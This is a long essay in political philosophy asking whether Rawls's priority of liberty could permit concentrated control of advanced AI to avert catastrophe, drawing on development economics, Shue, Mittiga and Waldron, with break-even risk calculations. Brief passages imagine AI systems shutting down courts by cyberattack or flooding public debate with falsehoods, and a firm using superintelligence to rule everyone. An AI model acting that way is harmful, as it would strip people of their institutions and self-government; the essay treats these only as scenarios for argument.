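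That last step could help the defenders of concentrated control. Extinction would end everyone's ability to form a plan of life, and if a restriction is the best way to protect this ability, Taylor's reasoning seems to permit it. He applies the reasoning only to societies still too poor, and says that above the threshold a society may not sacrifice basic liberties for lower goods such as wealth. But survival is not obviously a lower good, since nobody can form a plan without it. The hierarchy of interests is therefore a much clearer reason against trading liberty for prosperity than against trading it for survival.

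In one passage, Taylor says that a "continual, looming threat of violent death" from civil unrest or unchecked crime would make it difficult to exercise this kind of autonomy, so everyone needs a minimum of security. He has in mind violence that people live with from day to day. A risk that experts estimate but most of the public rarely thinks about would interfere less with people's plans, although someone who expected the world to end in ten years might see little point in training as a doctor.

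The 2003 version of Taylor's formal threshold also required that most citizens and officials respect the rule of law. This would make a lawless government an unfavorable condition, which conflicts with Rawls's separation of conditions from political will. Taylor does not repeat the requirement in 2014.

Taylor's argument also does not clearly give the political liberties the same priority as the others, since people can form a plan of life without the vote. Yet concentrated control would probably damage the political liberties most. They may help protect the other liberties, but Taylor doubts that they are indispensable for this. He imagines a country that picks a random tenth of its citizens to vote in each election. Politicians would still have to please a representative sample of the public, so they would have little reason to abuse the rest. He suggests defending the political liberties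 instead as the means by which citizens develop and exercise a sense of justice. A small council that governed AI without elections might leave religion and speech alone, and its critics would then have to rely on this second defense.

Some followers of Rawls think Taylor asks too much of citizens. Whitfield (2009), in *The Priority of Liberty*, objects that many reasonable people do not share Kant's ideal of autonomy, including believers who aim to live by revealed scripture. He bases the priority of liberty on what Rawls calls the strains of commitment. The parties must not agree to principles that the people they represent could not keep in good faith. Any of those people might hold their convictions as firmly as Socrates, who chose to die rather than give up his. However rare such people are, the parties cannot accept a principle that lets a government trade liberty of conscience for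 wealth. An exchange of liberty for survival may again be harder to exclude, since people might also find it hard to keep to a principle they expected to get them killed.

### Three societies

Suppose a country is so poor that it cannot pay judges or police outside its capital. Even if everyone there wanted the basic liberties, nobody could enforce them in most of the country. Conditions there are unfavorable on all the readings. The government may perhaps be justified in delaying national elections while it trains judges and builds courthouses, if that work requires the delay. It would not be justified in banning a minority religion, because the ban would not help to establish working courts. We would need historical evidence to know how often restricting political liberty has helped poor countries build such institutions.

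A second country is rich and at war. Its parliament meets, its courts hear cases and its newspapers criticize the generals. On the capacity reading, conditions are still favorable, and the government has to justify censorship or detention by appeal to the basic liberties themselves. If the enemy occupies a province and closes its courts, conditions become unfavorable in that province. If bombs fall every night on the main cities, Taylor's remark about violent death also begins to apply, because people who spend their nights in shelters may be unable to think about much else. The readings differ when the country might lose the war but daily life continues mostly as usual. Those who think danger is enough would have to decide whether defeat would threaten people's survival or only their government's.

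The third country is also rich and at peace. Experts estimate a one-in-ten chance that a new technology will kill everyone in the next twenty years. Elections take place on schedule, and citizens can read about the risk, argue over it and vote for a party that promises to reduce it. On the capacity reading, this country is above the threshold. It also passes Taylor's test, since its people have the schools, media and leisure they need to form their plans. Its conditions are unfavorable only if a one-in-ten risk of extinction is enough by itself to make them so.

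The answer would change if AI began to disable the country's institutions. AI systems might shut down the courts with cyberattacks, or flood public debate with so many convincing falsehoods that citizens could no longer tell what their government was doing. If the country could not repair the damage even if it had the political will, its conditions would be unfavorable in Rawls's sense.

By then it might be too late to prevent the catastrophe, which is a serious objection to the capacity reading. It would be fatal if a government could not act until its institutions failed, but a government above the threshold can still require safety tests and monitor large chip clusters, since neither measure restricts a basic liberty. If it wants to forbid research or publication, it can try to show that the ban protects other basic liberties.

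## Did poor countries have to postpone liberty in order to develop?

Rawls allows a society below the threshold to restrict some liberties when this is necessary to reach full liberty later, and he was partly thinking of poor countries. The claim that some poor countries have needed to do this is empirical, and economists have been able to test it more thoroughly than most claims about suspending liberty because dozens of countries have gained or lost democracy since 1960.

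### The case for development first

Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, while it grew from a fairly poor port into one of the richest places in Asia. In a speech in Tokyo, Lee (1992) said, "A country must first have economic development, then democracy may follow." He argued that elected governments in most new countries had failed to establish the stability and discipline that development requires. By his own account, published by the Philippine news site Philstar, he told a business conference in Manila the same month that a country needs "discipline more than democracy".

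Lee drew some of his evidence from the history of rich democracies. Britain gave some graduates and businessmen extra votes until 1948, and some American states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until 1965. Lee thought it unreasonable to expect a former colony to achieve at independence what had taken these countries about 200 years. He also thought elections could hinder development. In the Philippines and Pakistan, he said, landlords controlled their peasants' votes, filled the legislature, and then blocked land reform and schooling. This is probably his best argument, because elections that worked this way might keep people too poor and uneducated to make much use of their liberties.

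The political scientist Samuel Huntington had given a more general reason in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968). When a country modernizes, people move to cities, learn to read and make new demands on the government. If parties, courts and civil services grow more slowly than these demands, riots and coups follow. Huntington concluded that a state must have authority before anyone can usefully limit that authority.

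Defenders of this view often cite South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea grew rapidly under Park Chung-hee, a general who took power in a 1961 coup, and Taiwan grew rapidly under martial law, which lasted from 1949 to 1987. Both are now rich democracies, so they seem to have followed the sequence Lee described. Singapore has followed it only in part, since it holds elections but the same party has won all of them since 1959.

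Lee and Rawls both thought that postponing the equal vote was easier to justify than religious intolerance. Lee's description of good government includes the rule of law, religious freedom and as much personal freedom as is compatible with the freedom of others. He would mainly postpone the equal vote. He suggested property or educational qualifications for voters in towns, and representation by village headmen in the countryside.

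But Rawls allows the restriction only as a step towards equal liberty, whereas Lee says only that democracy "may" follow. Lee calls good government the real objective, and he says it is a flawed assumption that all people can contribute equally to the common good. Someone who holds that view has little reason to restore the equal vote when the country becomes rich.

Rawls requires the restriction to be necessary, so it is not enough that some countries developed under dictators. If poor countries that hold free elections develop about as well as poor dictatorships, then in general they did not have to postpone liberty.

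### Does democracy slow growth?

In *Democracy and Development* (2000), the political scientist Adam Przeworski and his coauthors compared dictatorships and democracies between 1950 and 1990. They found almost no difference in the average growth of total income.

A comparison of this kind can mislead because democracies and dictatorships differ in many other ways. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) therefore studied how income changed after countries moved from one to the other. Their data covered 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, with 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. They noticed that income per head usually dips shortly before a country becomes democratic, so they controlled for income in each of the previous four years to avoid confusing the effects of democracy with those of the slump.

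In the paper's preferred model, democracy raises income per head by about 0.79% in the first year. Each year after that, roughly 96.3% of the previous gain carries over and democracy adds another 0.79%, so the total keeps growing but levels off at 0.79/(1 − 0.963), or about 21%. After 25 years the gain is 16.9%. The figure people usually quote from the paper, about 20% after 25 years, is closer to the 20–25% that its other two methods give.

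The gain did not depend on how rich a country was at the start, which is direct evidence against Lee. It was larger in countries where more people had been to secondary school, which fits his view that education helps democracy work.

Later work suggests that the gain is smaller. Acemoglu and his coauthors assume that worldwide forces such as technological progress raise income equally in every country. Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, use the same data without the countries that have few years of records, and let some countries benefit from technology more than others. In one of their models the initial gain is slightly larger, at 0.95%, but 16.4% of it fades each year instead of 3.7%, so the long-run effect is 0.95/0.164, or about 6%. Their estimates range from 4% to 6% and are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Eberhardt's comment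 on the original paper, also titled *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, shows that dropping a few observations can change the result. His own method still gives a positive effect, but only about half as large.

These disagreements are hard to settle because the world has fewer than 200 countries and most of them rarely change regime. Doucette (2024), in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, randomly paired real income histories with real political histories and added an effect of known size. The usual method detected the effect in 80% of trials only when the added effect made democracies about 16% richer. When he ran many plausible analyses on the real data, the average estimate was 9%. If the true effect is about that size, many studies will miss it, and those that find it will tend to exaggerate it.

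Studies of countries that lose democracy are more relevant to proposals to suspend it. *Covariate-Balanced Weighted Stacked Difference-in-Differences* (2026) matches countries that changed regime with similar countries that did not. It finds lasting losses after moves to autocracy and at most weak gains after moves to democracy. The matched countries had already been diverging before the change, so the comparison is imperfect. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt (2025), in *Democracy in Decline*, find that countries whose democracies collapsed between 1999 and 2023 lost about 1.5% of income per head on average, and 4–6% after two decades. Most of the loss came from the end of free and fair elections, which Lee would postpone, and much less came from weaker courts and less free speech.

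Two other recent papers are more favorable to Lee. *The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio 2026) divides governments into democracies, autocracies and hybrids, which combine elements of both. Autocracies do about as well as democracies, but hybrids have roughly 20% lower income per head than either. One explanation is that rival elites in a hybrid each take what they can, and none of them has a strong interest in the economy as a whole. This result supports outright autocracy more than it supports Lee's restricted vote, which would probably produce a hybrid. Hybrids last almost 15 years on average, so they are not just a brief stage on the way to democracy.

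The main dissent is *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita 2025), which finds that democracy has reduced growth since 2000. Narita estimates that a rise of one standard deviation on a continuous scale of democracy, about the difference between Mexico and Denmark, lowered growth by 2.2 percentage points a year between 2001 and 2019. Authoritarian governments may inflate their growth figures, but he gets similar results using satellite measurements of light at night. He suggests that populism and protectionism have discouraged trade and investment in democracies.

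To separate cause from correlation, Narita uses historical facts that influenced which countries became democratic, such as the death rates of European settlers and the origin of a country's legal system. The method works only if these facts affect recent growth through democracy alone. He applies techniques that allow for some of them affecting growth in other ways, but colonial history may have shaped education, trade and much else. The estimated effect is also suspiciously large. China and the United States are three standard deviations apart, which implies a difference in growth of 6.6 points a year. That is nearly the whole gap between them in that period, so little of the gap is left to be explained by China being much poorer and having more catching up to do.

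On balance, democracy probably helped growth a little in the late twentieth century, and its effect since then is less certain. The evidence does not show that poor countries generally had to postpone democracy. Botswana is one of the clear counterexamples. It has held competitive elections since it became independent in 1966, when it was one of the poorest countries in the world, and its economy was among the fastest-growing for decades. Because these findings are averages, a particular country may still have needed a period of authoritarian rule, but its government would have to show why that country was an exception.

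### Famine and the meaning of development

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection in *Development as Freedom* (1999), arguing that political and civil liberties are part of development, along with health, education and income. On this view, a country that grows richer while its people lose the right to speak or vote has developed in one way and regressed in another. Public discussion also helps people decide which needs matter most, so a government that forbids it may pursue the wrong goals.

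Sen also observed that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Governments that face elections have a strong reason to prevent famine, and newspapers tell them where food is running out. Between 1958 and 1961, a famine in China killed perhaps 30 million people. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, no newspaper could contradict them, and the government kept taking grain from villages that had none to spare. India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947.

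But India has done much less well against ordinary hunger, which kills gradually and attracts less attention. Democracy seems to help most when a disaster is visible and voters can easily blame someone for it.

### Miracles, disasters and the cases people remember

Authoritarian development has such a good reputation despite the similar averages partly because results vary more among autocracies. Przeworski and his coauthors found that dictatorships accounted for most of the economic miracles and most of the disasters. In *Democracy and the Variability of Economic Performance* (2002), the economists Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira also found that growth varied more among autocratic countries.

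A likely reason is that more depends on the ruler in an autocracy. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied leaders who died in office from accidents or natural causes. Because the timing of these deaths had little to do with the economy, a change in growth afterwards probably reflected the change of leader. They found the strongest effects in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints. Autocracies also differ in who holds power and how, and Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt compare them to Tolstoy's unhappy families, each unhappy in its own way.

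When growth rates vary widely, selection bias can easily mislead. Imagine ten democracies that all grow by 2% a year and ten autocracies, of which two grow by 8%, six grow by 2% and two shrink by 4%. Both groups average 2%. After 25 years, the two successful autocracies are almost seven times as rich as when they started, and the two failures have lost nearly two-thirds of their income. Someone who studies only the successful autocracies will conclude that autocracy adds six percentage points of growth a year.

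People who make this argument cite Singapore and South Korea far more often than Burma or Zaire, which stagnated or became poorer under military rulers. Lee noted that Nigeria had had four elected governments and six military ones since 1960. He concluded that no election there had produced a good government, but did not ask whether any of the coups had. Inquirer's *Leni 2.0* (2022) criticizes Philippine politicians for using Lee's remark about discipline to argue that their country needs an authoritarian leader. The Philippines had already had one, Ferdinand Marcos, whose rule ended in 1986 after a deep recession.

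The data also have a less obvious bias. Dictatorships often fall during economic crises, as the dip that Acemoglu and colleagues found suggests. The dictatorships that remain are therefore the more successful ones, while new democracies start out with damaged economies. A comparison that ignores this will make dictatorship look better for growth than it is.

### What carries over to an AI transition?

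People who would suspend some liberties until AI is safe also promise to restore them later. South Korea shows why this promise is doubtful even when the policy succeeds. In 1972, after a decade of rapid growth, President Park Chung Hee abolished direct presidential elections. They returned in 1987, after huge protests. Growth may have helped by creating a larger and better educated middle class, but the rulers gave way under pressure. Citizens had some power over them because the government needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that could run its economy and police with AI would need its citizens much less, so the promise would be harder to enforce.

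Both proposals also depend on finding good rulers. Acemoglu and his coauthors quote the columnist Thomas Friedman, who wrote in 2009 that one-party rule can have great advantages under "a reasonably enlightened group of people". Lee wanted leaders who saw themselves as trustees. Wanting such rulers does not give a country a way to find them, or to remove them if they change. Putting a council in charge of advanced AI would raise the same problem, and its members would also have to make good decisions about a technology that experts do not fully understand.

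The wide variation in results matters more for AI because there may be only one trial. When Zaire declined, its neighbors could learn from its mistakes and some of its people could leave. If a single council controlled advanced AI for the whole world, there would be no neighbors to learn from its mistakes and nowhere else to go. Defenders of the council can reply that an uncontrolled race is also a single trial, and perhaps a worse one. Suppose the race has a 10% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, and a council would reduce the chance of losing control of AI to 4%. If there is also an 8% chance that the council becomes a permanent dictatorship, the total risk rises to 12%. If that chance is 3%, the total falls to 7% and the council is worth having on this measure. We cannot get these probabilities from the development record, but it suggests that the chance of a bad ruler is not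 negligible.

Another difference is that control of AI is supposed to prevent a loss, whereas Lee wanted growth. This helps defenders of the trade in one respect, since an autocracy might be mediocre at raising incomes and still be good at stopping something dangerous. Narita offers some support from the Covid pandemic, estimating that one standard deviation more democracy led to about 22 more excess deaths per 100,000 people between 2020 and 2022, mainly because democracies adopted weaker and narrower restrictions at the beginning. However, the estimate relies on the same historical facts as his work on growth, and satellite images cannot be used to check a government's death counts. Some democracies, including Taiwan and New Zealand, kept deaths very low in the first two years.

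Famine is also a closer comparison because it shows what happens when officials hide bad news from their own government. Researchers in a secret AI project might conceal worrying test results for the same reason that Chinese officials exaggerated their harvests. The other part of Sen's explanation, that voters punish a government for a famine they can see, applies less well to AI, because a catastrophe might come without an earlier disaster from which voters could learn what to demand.

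The countries that lead in AI are already rich, and many of their people are already free. This strengthens the case against suspending liberty, because a country with working courts and schools cannot claim that it needs time to build them. Defenders of a suspension might argue that a rich country would return to liberty afterward, since Przeworski and his coauthors found that no democracy in their data had collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. But the finding supports this only weakly, because these countries had mostly kept their elections.

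Defenders can also accept that suspending democracy makes people poorer. Preventing human extinction would be well worth losing 4–6% of income over two decades. But to show that a suspension was necessary, they would need evidence that concentrated control prevents catastrophes better than a free society can, and studies of economic growth do not provide it.

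## Can liberty be limited for the sake of liberty when a catastrophe threatens every liberty?

On most readings of Rawls, the priority of liberty applies in full in a rich country with working courts. Defenders of concentrated control can accept this and still argue that control is permissible, because dead people cannot worship, vote or speak, and a government that prevents human extinction therefore protects every liberty of everyone alive. On this view, a ten-year ban on some kinds of research looks like a small loss of liberty for the sake of a very large gain.

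### Two kinds of permitted limitation

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls allows a government to limit liberty in two ways. It may reduce a liberty equally for everyone if this strengthens the total system of liberty that all citizens share. Rawls judges this from the standpoint of a representative citizen, who must find it a gain for their freedom on balance. The government may also give some citizens less liberty than others if those with less can accept the arrangement because it makes their own freedom more secure.

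Plans for controlling AI may involve both. A ban on publishing methods for building superintelligence applies equally to everyone, although it mostly affects people in the field. A council that governs AI without elections makes political liberty unequal, because its members have a power that other citizens lack. Those citizens must be able to accept the inequality as a gain for their own freedom. Similarly, a government that excluded Chinese nationals from AI companies would have to justify the rule to the researchers it excluded.

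Rawls's closest precedent for a safety law is a gun ban. He imagines rival religious sects collecting weapons and forming armed bands. The government bans firearms, and courts may convict anyone who has a weapon in their house unless they can show that somebody else put it there. Not knowing about the weapon is no defense, and neither is having taken reasonable care. This conflicts with the rule of law, which normally protects people from punishment for things they could not help. Rawls thinks citizens might still accept the law as the lesser loss of liberty, because armed bands threaten the average citizen's freedom much more than the risk of a wrongful conviction does. He adds that the penalties must not be too severe, since prison is a drastic loss of liberty.

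A government could write a similar law for AI chips. Anyone with an unregistered cluster of advanced chips on their premises would be liable, whether or not they knew what it was for. If the penalty were a fine and the loss of the chips, Rawls's reasoning would probably support the law, since he lets a government act on a serious danger before the fighting begins. The gun case gives much less support to concentrated control, because there the danger is already visible, ordinary courts apply the law, and the burden on each citizen is fairly small.

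The danger in the gun case also comes from injustice, which Rawls treats differently from a natural limit on liberty, such as the lesser liberty of children. He says that people's tendency to act unjustly depends largely on their institutions. So if a company puts everyone at risk because it profits from haste, a government should ask whether it could change the company's incentives, perhaps through stricter liability, before limiting anyone's basic liberties.

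### Is a threat to life a threat to liberty?

Some security is a basic liberty, because Rawls's list includes freedom from physical assault. A government that imprisons a violent man to protect his neighbors is limiting liberty for the sake of liberty. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, their victims would also lose their freedom from assault. Accidents fit this argument less well. If an AI system that nobody meant to be dangerous shut down a country's power grid in winter, thousands of people might freeze, but nobody would have assaulted them.

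Hart raised the general problem in 1973. Many laws that nearly everyone accepts limit a basic liberty to prevent harm rather than to protect another basic liberty. For example, laws against libel, slander and gross invasions of privacy limit free speech, but privacy and reputation are not on Rawls's list. According to the lecture notes in Pomona College's *Hart on Rawls on liberty*, Hart doubted that Rawls meant his rule literally. One could ask what the parties in the original position would choose, but it isn't obvious that they could settle the right balance between speech and privacy.

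Edward (2022), in *The Hart-Rawls debate*, considers the reply that a follower of Rawls could keep the rule and give up the judgment that libel is wrong. Rawls tests his principles against people's considered moral judgments, but he also allows the principles to correct some of those judgments. Hart thought it would be extraordinary if Rawls's principles excluded laws against libel, and Edward doubts that people could easily abandon the judgments behind those laws. It would be harder still to give up the judgment that a government may stop someone from publishing instructions for starting a pandemic.

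A better reply is that some laws limit a liberty without touching its central range. People do not need to libel their neighbors to form a plan of life or judge whether their institutions are just, so a libel law leaves the central range of free speech alone. The same is probably true of a law against publishing a recipe for a virus. It is much less clear that a government could use this reply to defend a ban on teaching a whole field of research.

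Another way to answer Hart is to count every threat to life as a threat to liberty, but this creates the opposite problem, because the rule would then forbid almost nothing. A government could close churches each winter to prevent deaths from influenza and call this a limit on liberty for the sake of liberty.

The rule keeps some of its force if the government has to ask, as Rawls does, whether a representative citizen would regard a restriction as a gain in freedom. Closing churches every year to prevent influenza would probably fail this test, because it would limit the religious liberty of all churchgoers to prevent the deaths of a small fraction of them. The government also could not count higher incomes or smoother administration as benefits. But extinction would take every liberty from everyone, so even a modest reduction in its probability might outweigh a serious restriction. The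 priority of liberty therefore does not in principle rule out strict control of AI.

### Security as a precondition of rights

The philosopher Henry Shue goes further in *Basic Rights* (1980), arguing that nobody can enjoy any right without security. On his account, someone who has a right to a thing can demand that society guarantee their actual enjoyment of it against standard threats. If the law lets people hold public meetings but a gang beats everyone who attends, Shue would say that these people do not enjoy a right to assemble. A society that recognizes any rights must therefore protect people from violence. In the chapter *Security and Subsistence*, he applies the same reasoning to food, shelter, and clean air and water, which people also need to enjoy their other rights. A post on Oxford University Press's blog makes the point that people who die prematurely have no functioning political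 rights.

Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, applies Shue's analysis to the debate over civil liberties after the 2001 terrorist attacks. Many people thought they would be safer if they gave up some rights. One response is that people should be braver and accept more danger to keep their rights. Waldron had written earlier about the image of a balance between liberty and security but had not directly considered whether security might be a precondition of having any rights. If rights are worth nothing without security, he observes, the call for bravery is misconceived, because people who accepted the danger would lose the rights they hoped to keep.

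Whether insecurity deprives people of a right depends on how severe it is. A woman who expects gunmen to shoot her at the polling station has no real right to vote, but a woman with a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a terrorist attack can vote as usual. Some critics reject Shue's claim altogether. Yonehara (2021), in *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?*, reports that the philosopher Thomas Pogge offered a counterexample to it. Some journalists keep publishing despite death threats, which suggests that people can use at least some rights without being safe.

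Shue's claim gives a government a strong reason to prevent an AI catastrophe ten years from now, since people must be alive to use their rights. But it doesn't follow that their liberties are worthless now, so citizens who gave them up would lose something valuable.

Shue also thinks some liberties are as basic as security. Reason's *Wrong about Rights*, a critical review of his book, explains that the main one is political participation, which he considers necessary to guarantee security and subsistence as rights. A kind dictator might keep his subjects safe, but they could not make him continue if he changed his mind. Protection from AI by a council with weak checks could be just as precarious. Shue also includes freedom of movement, but he allows conscription and controls on emigration, so this right might not help an AI researcher whose government forbids them to leave.

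These basic rights may also conflict. Woodward (2002), in *Shue on Basic Rights*, argues that Shue's reasoning implies a duty to establish a world government, whose coercive power would undermine other rights that the same reasoning supports. Worldwide control of AI would raise a similar problem because an organization that could stop every dangerous project could also threaten the people it is meant to protect.

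### The argument over climate emergencies

Political theorists have had a similar dispute about climate change. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, distinguishes two standards a legitimate government has to meet. Foundational legitimacy requires it to keep its citizens safe, which includes securing food and water, providing disaster relief and defending the country. Contingent legitimacy requires it to use power in ways acceptable to the people subject to it. Today this mostly means democracy and individual rights, but Mittiga thinks what counts as acceptable changes with circumstances.

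Mittiga says the two standards are usually compatible in "normal, reasonably favorable conditions". In an emergency they may conflict, and then safety should come first, even if the government has to relax or suspend some democratic procedures or rights. His examples include war and the restrictions on movement during the Covid pandemic. He also notes that voters have defeated even modest carbon taxes, and that free speech rights have made it very hard to regulate climate disinformation. He offers the argument as a warning that people who don't want authoritarian power to become legitimate should prevent the crises that only such power could solve.

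On this view, safety outranks liberty while the emergency lasts, so a government would not have to show that its emergency measures leave people with more liberty, as it would under Rawls's rule. Mittiga also suggests that a government may already lack foundational legitimacy if it could not respond to a later threat, even though its citizens are safe and well fed now. The government of a rich, peaceful country with a one-in-ten chance of an AI catastrophe might fail this standard even if the country's courts and elections worked well.

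The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, questions whether the two standards are separate. Every society has some crime and disorder, and how much citizens should accept is a political question, as is how much climate risk is too much. If people need an acceptable procedure to decide when they are unsafe, safety cannot simply override the demand for acceptable procedures. The objection is at least as serious for AI, because estimates of the risk differ so widely that whether the situation counted as an emergency would depend largely on whose estimate was believed.

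The best-known reply to arguments like Mittiga's is *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* (2025), by Nomi Claire Lazar (not the Lazar who wrote *Automatic Authorities*) and Jeremy Wallace. They would reserve emergency powers for situations in which normal legislation is impossible or inappropriate. They regard climate change as urgent and dangerous but not sudden or temporary, so they think there is time to make laws. They also think democracies do better on climate because their institutions are more flexible, their leaders are accountable and information flows more freely. In Good Authority's *Can democracy solve the climate crisis?*, Wallace concedes that democracies are not doing enough but says authoritarian governments have, if anything, a worse record.

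In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) replies that he agrees with them about emergency powers. Such powers must be necessary, meaning that no other viable option would work quickly enough or on a large enough scale, must have a reasonable chance of ending the emergency, and must go no further than it requires. He says that a good climate policy does not make a fully authoritarian government like China's legitimate.

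Mittiga disagrees about whether climate change is an emergency. Suppose scientists discover an asteroid that will very probably hit the Earth by the end of the century, and countries can prevent the worst if they start now and keep working for several decades. Mittiga thinks this should count as an emergency that could justify special legal measures, even though the danger is not sudden and the response is not brief.

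Mittiga also disputes the claim that democracies do better. He finds no good evidence that either type of government has an advantage and points out that annual global emissions have grown by more than 50% since 1992. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) partly supports him. It agrees with Lazar and Wallace that authoritarianism is not the answer, but it does not treat the type of government as the main constraint, because fossil-fuel interests can capture both democracies and autocracies.

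The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. In *A Reply to Our Critics*, Lazar and Wallace deny that they endorse existing institutions as they are. In an interview with Szombati (2025), *Why Eco-Authoritarianism Is Not the Solution*, they also discuss how well-designed emergency laws could be useful. Mittiga would like citizens' assemblies, ideally with members chosen by lot, to have legal authority over climate policy, and he expects that winning it would take mass protest and disobedience. He calls this both more democratic and more authoritarian, because the assemblies might impose heavy burdens on people who profit from pollution. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, also thinks the risk of extinction is most promising as a justification for protest and resistance. An appeal to survival can therefore support giving more power to citizens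 as well as to the state.

The asteroid example shows that a slow danger can be an emergency. But a legislature with several decades to prepare could raise taxes to pay for spacecraft without suspending anyone's liberties. Lazar and Wallace's point about time therefore matters more than their point about suddenness. How far that point applies to AI depends on how much time there is. A legislature could probably pass a law on monitoring chips within a year or two, but that might be too late if a company were a few months away from superintelligence.

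Even then, the limits Mittiga sets would exclude much of what concentrated control involves. An official might need the power to halt a training run immediately, but it is hard to see why this would require postponing elections for ten years or giving a council its own police.

### How much risk of dictatorship would be worth accepting?

Rawls thinks every society needs some coercive power, because people who suspect others of breaking the rules are tempted to break them too. But an agency that can punish people costs money and may wrongly interfere with their freedom. His general test is that creating such an agency is rational only if these disadvantages are smaller than the loss of liberty from instability without it.

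We can apply a rough version of this test to AI with invented numbers. Suppose again that concentrated control would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone from 10% to 4%. Let *q* be the probability that the leaders never give up their power if there is no catastrophe. The total chance that people permanently lose their liberty under concentrated control is then 0.04 + 0.96*q*, where the first term is the chance of catastrophe and the second is the chance that people avoid it but the leaders keep their power.

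Control lowers the total risk only if

0.04 + 0.96*q* < 0.10,

so *q* must be below 0.06/0.96, or 6.25%. The same calculation gives very different limits for other estimates:

| Chance of catastrophe without control | Chance with control | *q* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 8% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 4% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 20% | 37.5% |

Someone can accept a considerable risk of dictatorship if they think the danger is very large and expect control to work well against it, but very little if they think the danger is small or doubt that control would reduce it much. Nobody knows *q*, but AI could make it higher than in past emergencies if rulers no longer needed human soldiers and workers.

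Defenders of control can object that the calculation assumes liberty is safe without control. A private company might build superintelligence first and leave a few people in charge of everyone else. If there were a 5% chance of this in a world that had avoided catastrophe, the total risk without control would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5%. Control would then be worth having if *q* were below about 10.9%.

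The calculation also leaves out milder alternatives. Rawls says that the best arrangement minimizes the dangers to liberty, so control must be better than these alternatives as well as better than doing nothing. Suppose *q* is 3%, so that control leaves a total risk of 6.9%. Mandatory testing and chip monitoring might reduce the chance of catastrophe only to 6%, but have only a 0.5% chance of leading to permanent dictatorship. Their total risk would be about 6.5%, so control would be the wrong choice even though it passes the break-even test.

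The calculation also omits the liberty that people would certainly lose while control lasted. Suppose control takes away a fifth of a person's liberty for ten years out of fifty, or 4% of the total. If we count this loss only when both disasters are avoided, *q* must be below about 2.3% instead of 6.25%. But the "fifth" is a judgment about how much the lost liberties matter, not a measurement. As the notes from Pomona College explain, Hart thought conflicts between liberties could be resolved only by asking which liberty is more valuable.

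Finally, the calculation treats extinction and permanent dictatorship as equally bad. If dictatorship were half as bad as extinction, *q* could be as high as 12.5%. If it were twice as bad, because it might keep billions of people in misery for centuries, the limit would be about 3.1%. Whether Rawls's rule allows a weight depends on the reason for it. Someone who thinks dictatorship is less bad than extinction because a dictator could leave people free to practice their religion is still comparing liberties, which the rule allows. But if they think instead that life without liberty is better than no life at all, they may well be right, but they are trading liberty for survival and need a different argument from the claim that control protects liberty.

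## What is wrong with weighing liberty against security?

Calculating a break-even figure for concentrated control means treating a whole population as one person. The figure leaves out who would lose liberty and who would become safer, and these may be different people. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised this problem after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, when many Americans thought their country had to strike a new balance between liberty and security.

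### What the image of balance assumes

Waldron (2003), in *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance*, begins with a precise version of the argument for a new balance. He measures risk as the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. Any amount of liberty carries some risk, because some people will use their liberty to hurt others. Suppose a society allows as much liberty as it can without exceeding the most risk it is willing to bear, and then learns that the risk is much greater than it thought. If it still won't bear more risk than it originally agreed to, it has to accept less liberty.

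For example, a country might let anyone download a powerful AI model because it thinks there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone will use the model to make a virus that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is one death a year. New tests then suggest that the chance is 1 in 100, so the expected loss is 100 deaths a year. If the country would accept at most one expected death a year, it must restrict the model.

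But Waldron points out that a society could start from the least liberty it will accept instead of the greatest risk it will accept. It would then have to respond to the same discovery with more courage rather than less liberty. The new facts alone do not determine whether it should accept less liberty or more risk, and Waldron thinks that people in practice adjust both.

### Waldron's objections

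Weighing liberty against security is awkward for anyone who believes in rights, because a right is supposed to hold even when overriding it would be useful. Rawls's priority of liberty is a strict version of this idea. In *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*, Waldron (2010) accepts that a very large increase in danger may be a reason to rethink some rights. But he says the law made certain rights, such as the right not to be tortured, absolute because frightened people are tempted to abandon them.

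He also worries about what the state will do with its new powers. A government that can read private messages to find terrorists can also read its opponents' messages. *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* (Meisels 2005) quotes his view that states seldom use a power "only for the purposes for which it is given". A measure may therefore make people safer from terrorists but less safe from their own government, in which case security counts both for and against it.

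Another objection is that a measure may comfort people without protecting them. Waldron observes that people who call for a new balance often have no idea how much their proposals would affect the terrorist threat. Some want reprisal or want to see the government do something dramatic. A government that closed a well-known AI laboratory after an accident might satisfy the public while similar work went on elsewhere.

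Comfort still has some value. Waldron, in *Safety and security*, argues that fear is itself part of insecurity, so reducing people's fear makes them more secure even if their chance of being attacked stays the same. But reducing that fear may harm other people. He asks what a government should do if locking up all the young Muslim men in its cities were the only way to calm the public's irrational fears.

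### Who loses and who gains

Waldron's remaining objection is about distribution. In his 2010 book he distinguishes trade-offs within one person's life from trade-offs between people. Someone who has to wear a seatbelt gives up a little freedom and becomes safer. Airport security is much like this, since all passengers put up with the search and benefit from it. But if an airline removes some Muslim men from a flight because another passenger saw them praying, the men lose their liberty and the other passengers get any increase in safety.

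The invented figures below show how an average can hide this. A government detains members of a minority without trial to prevent terrorist attacks. Liberty is on a scale from 0 to 100, and risk is the yearly chance, per million people, of being killed by terrorists or the police.

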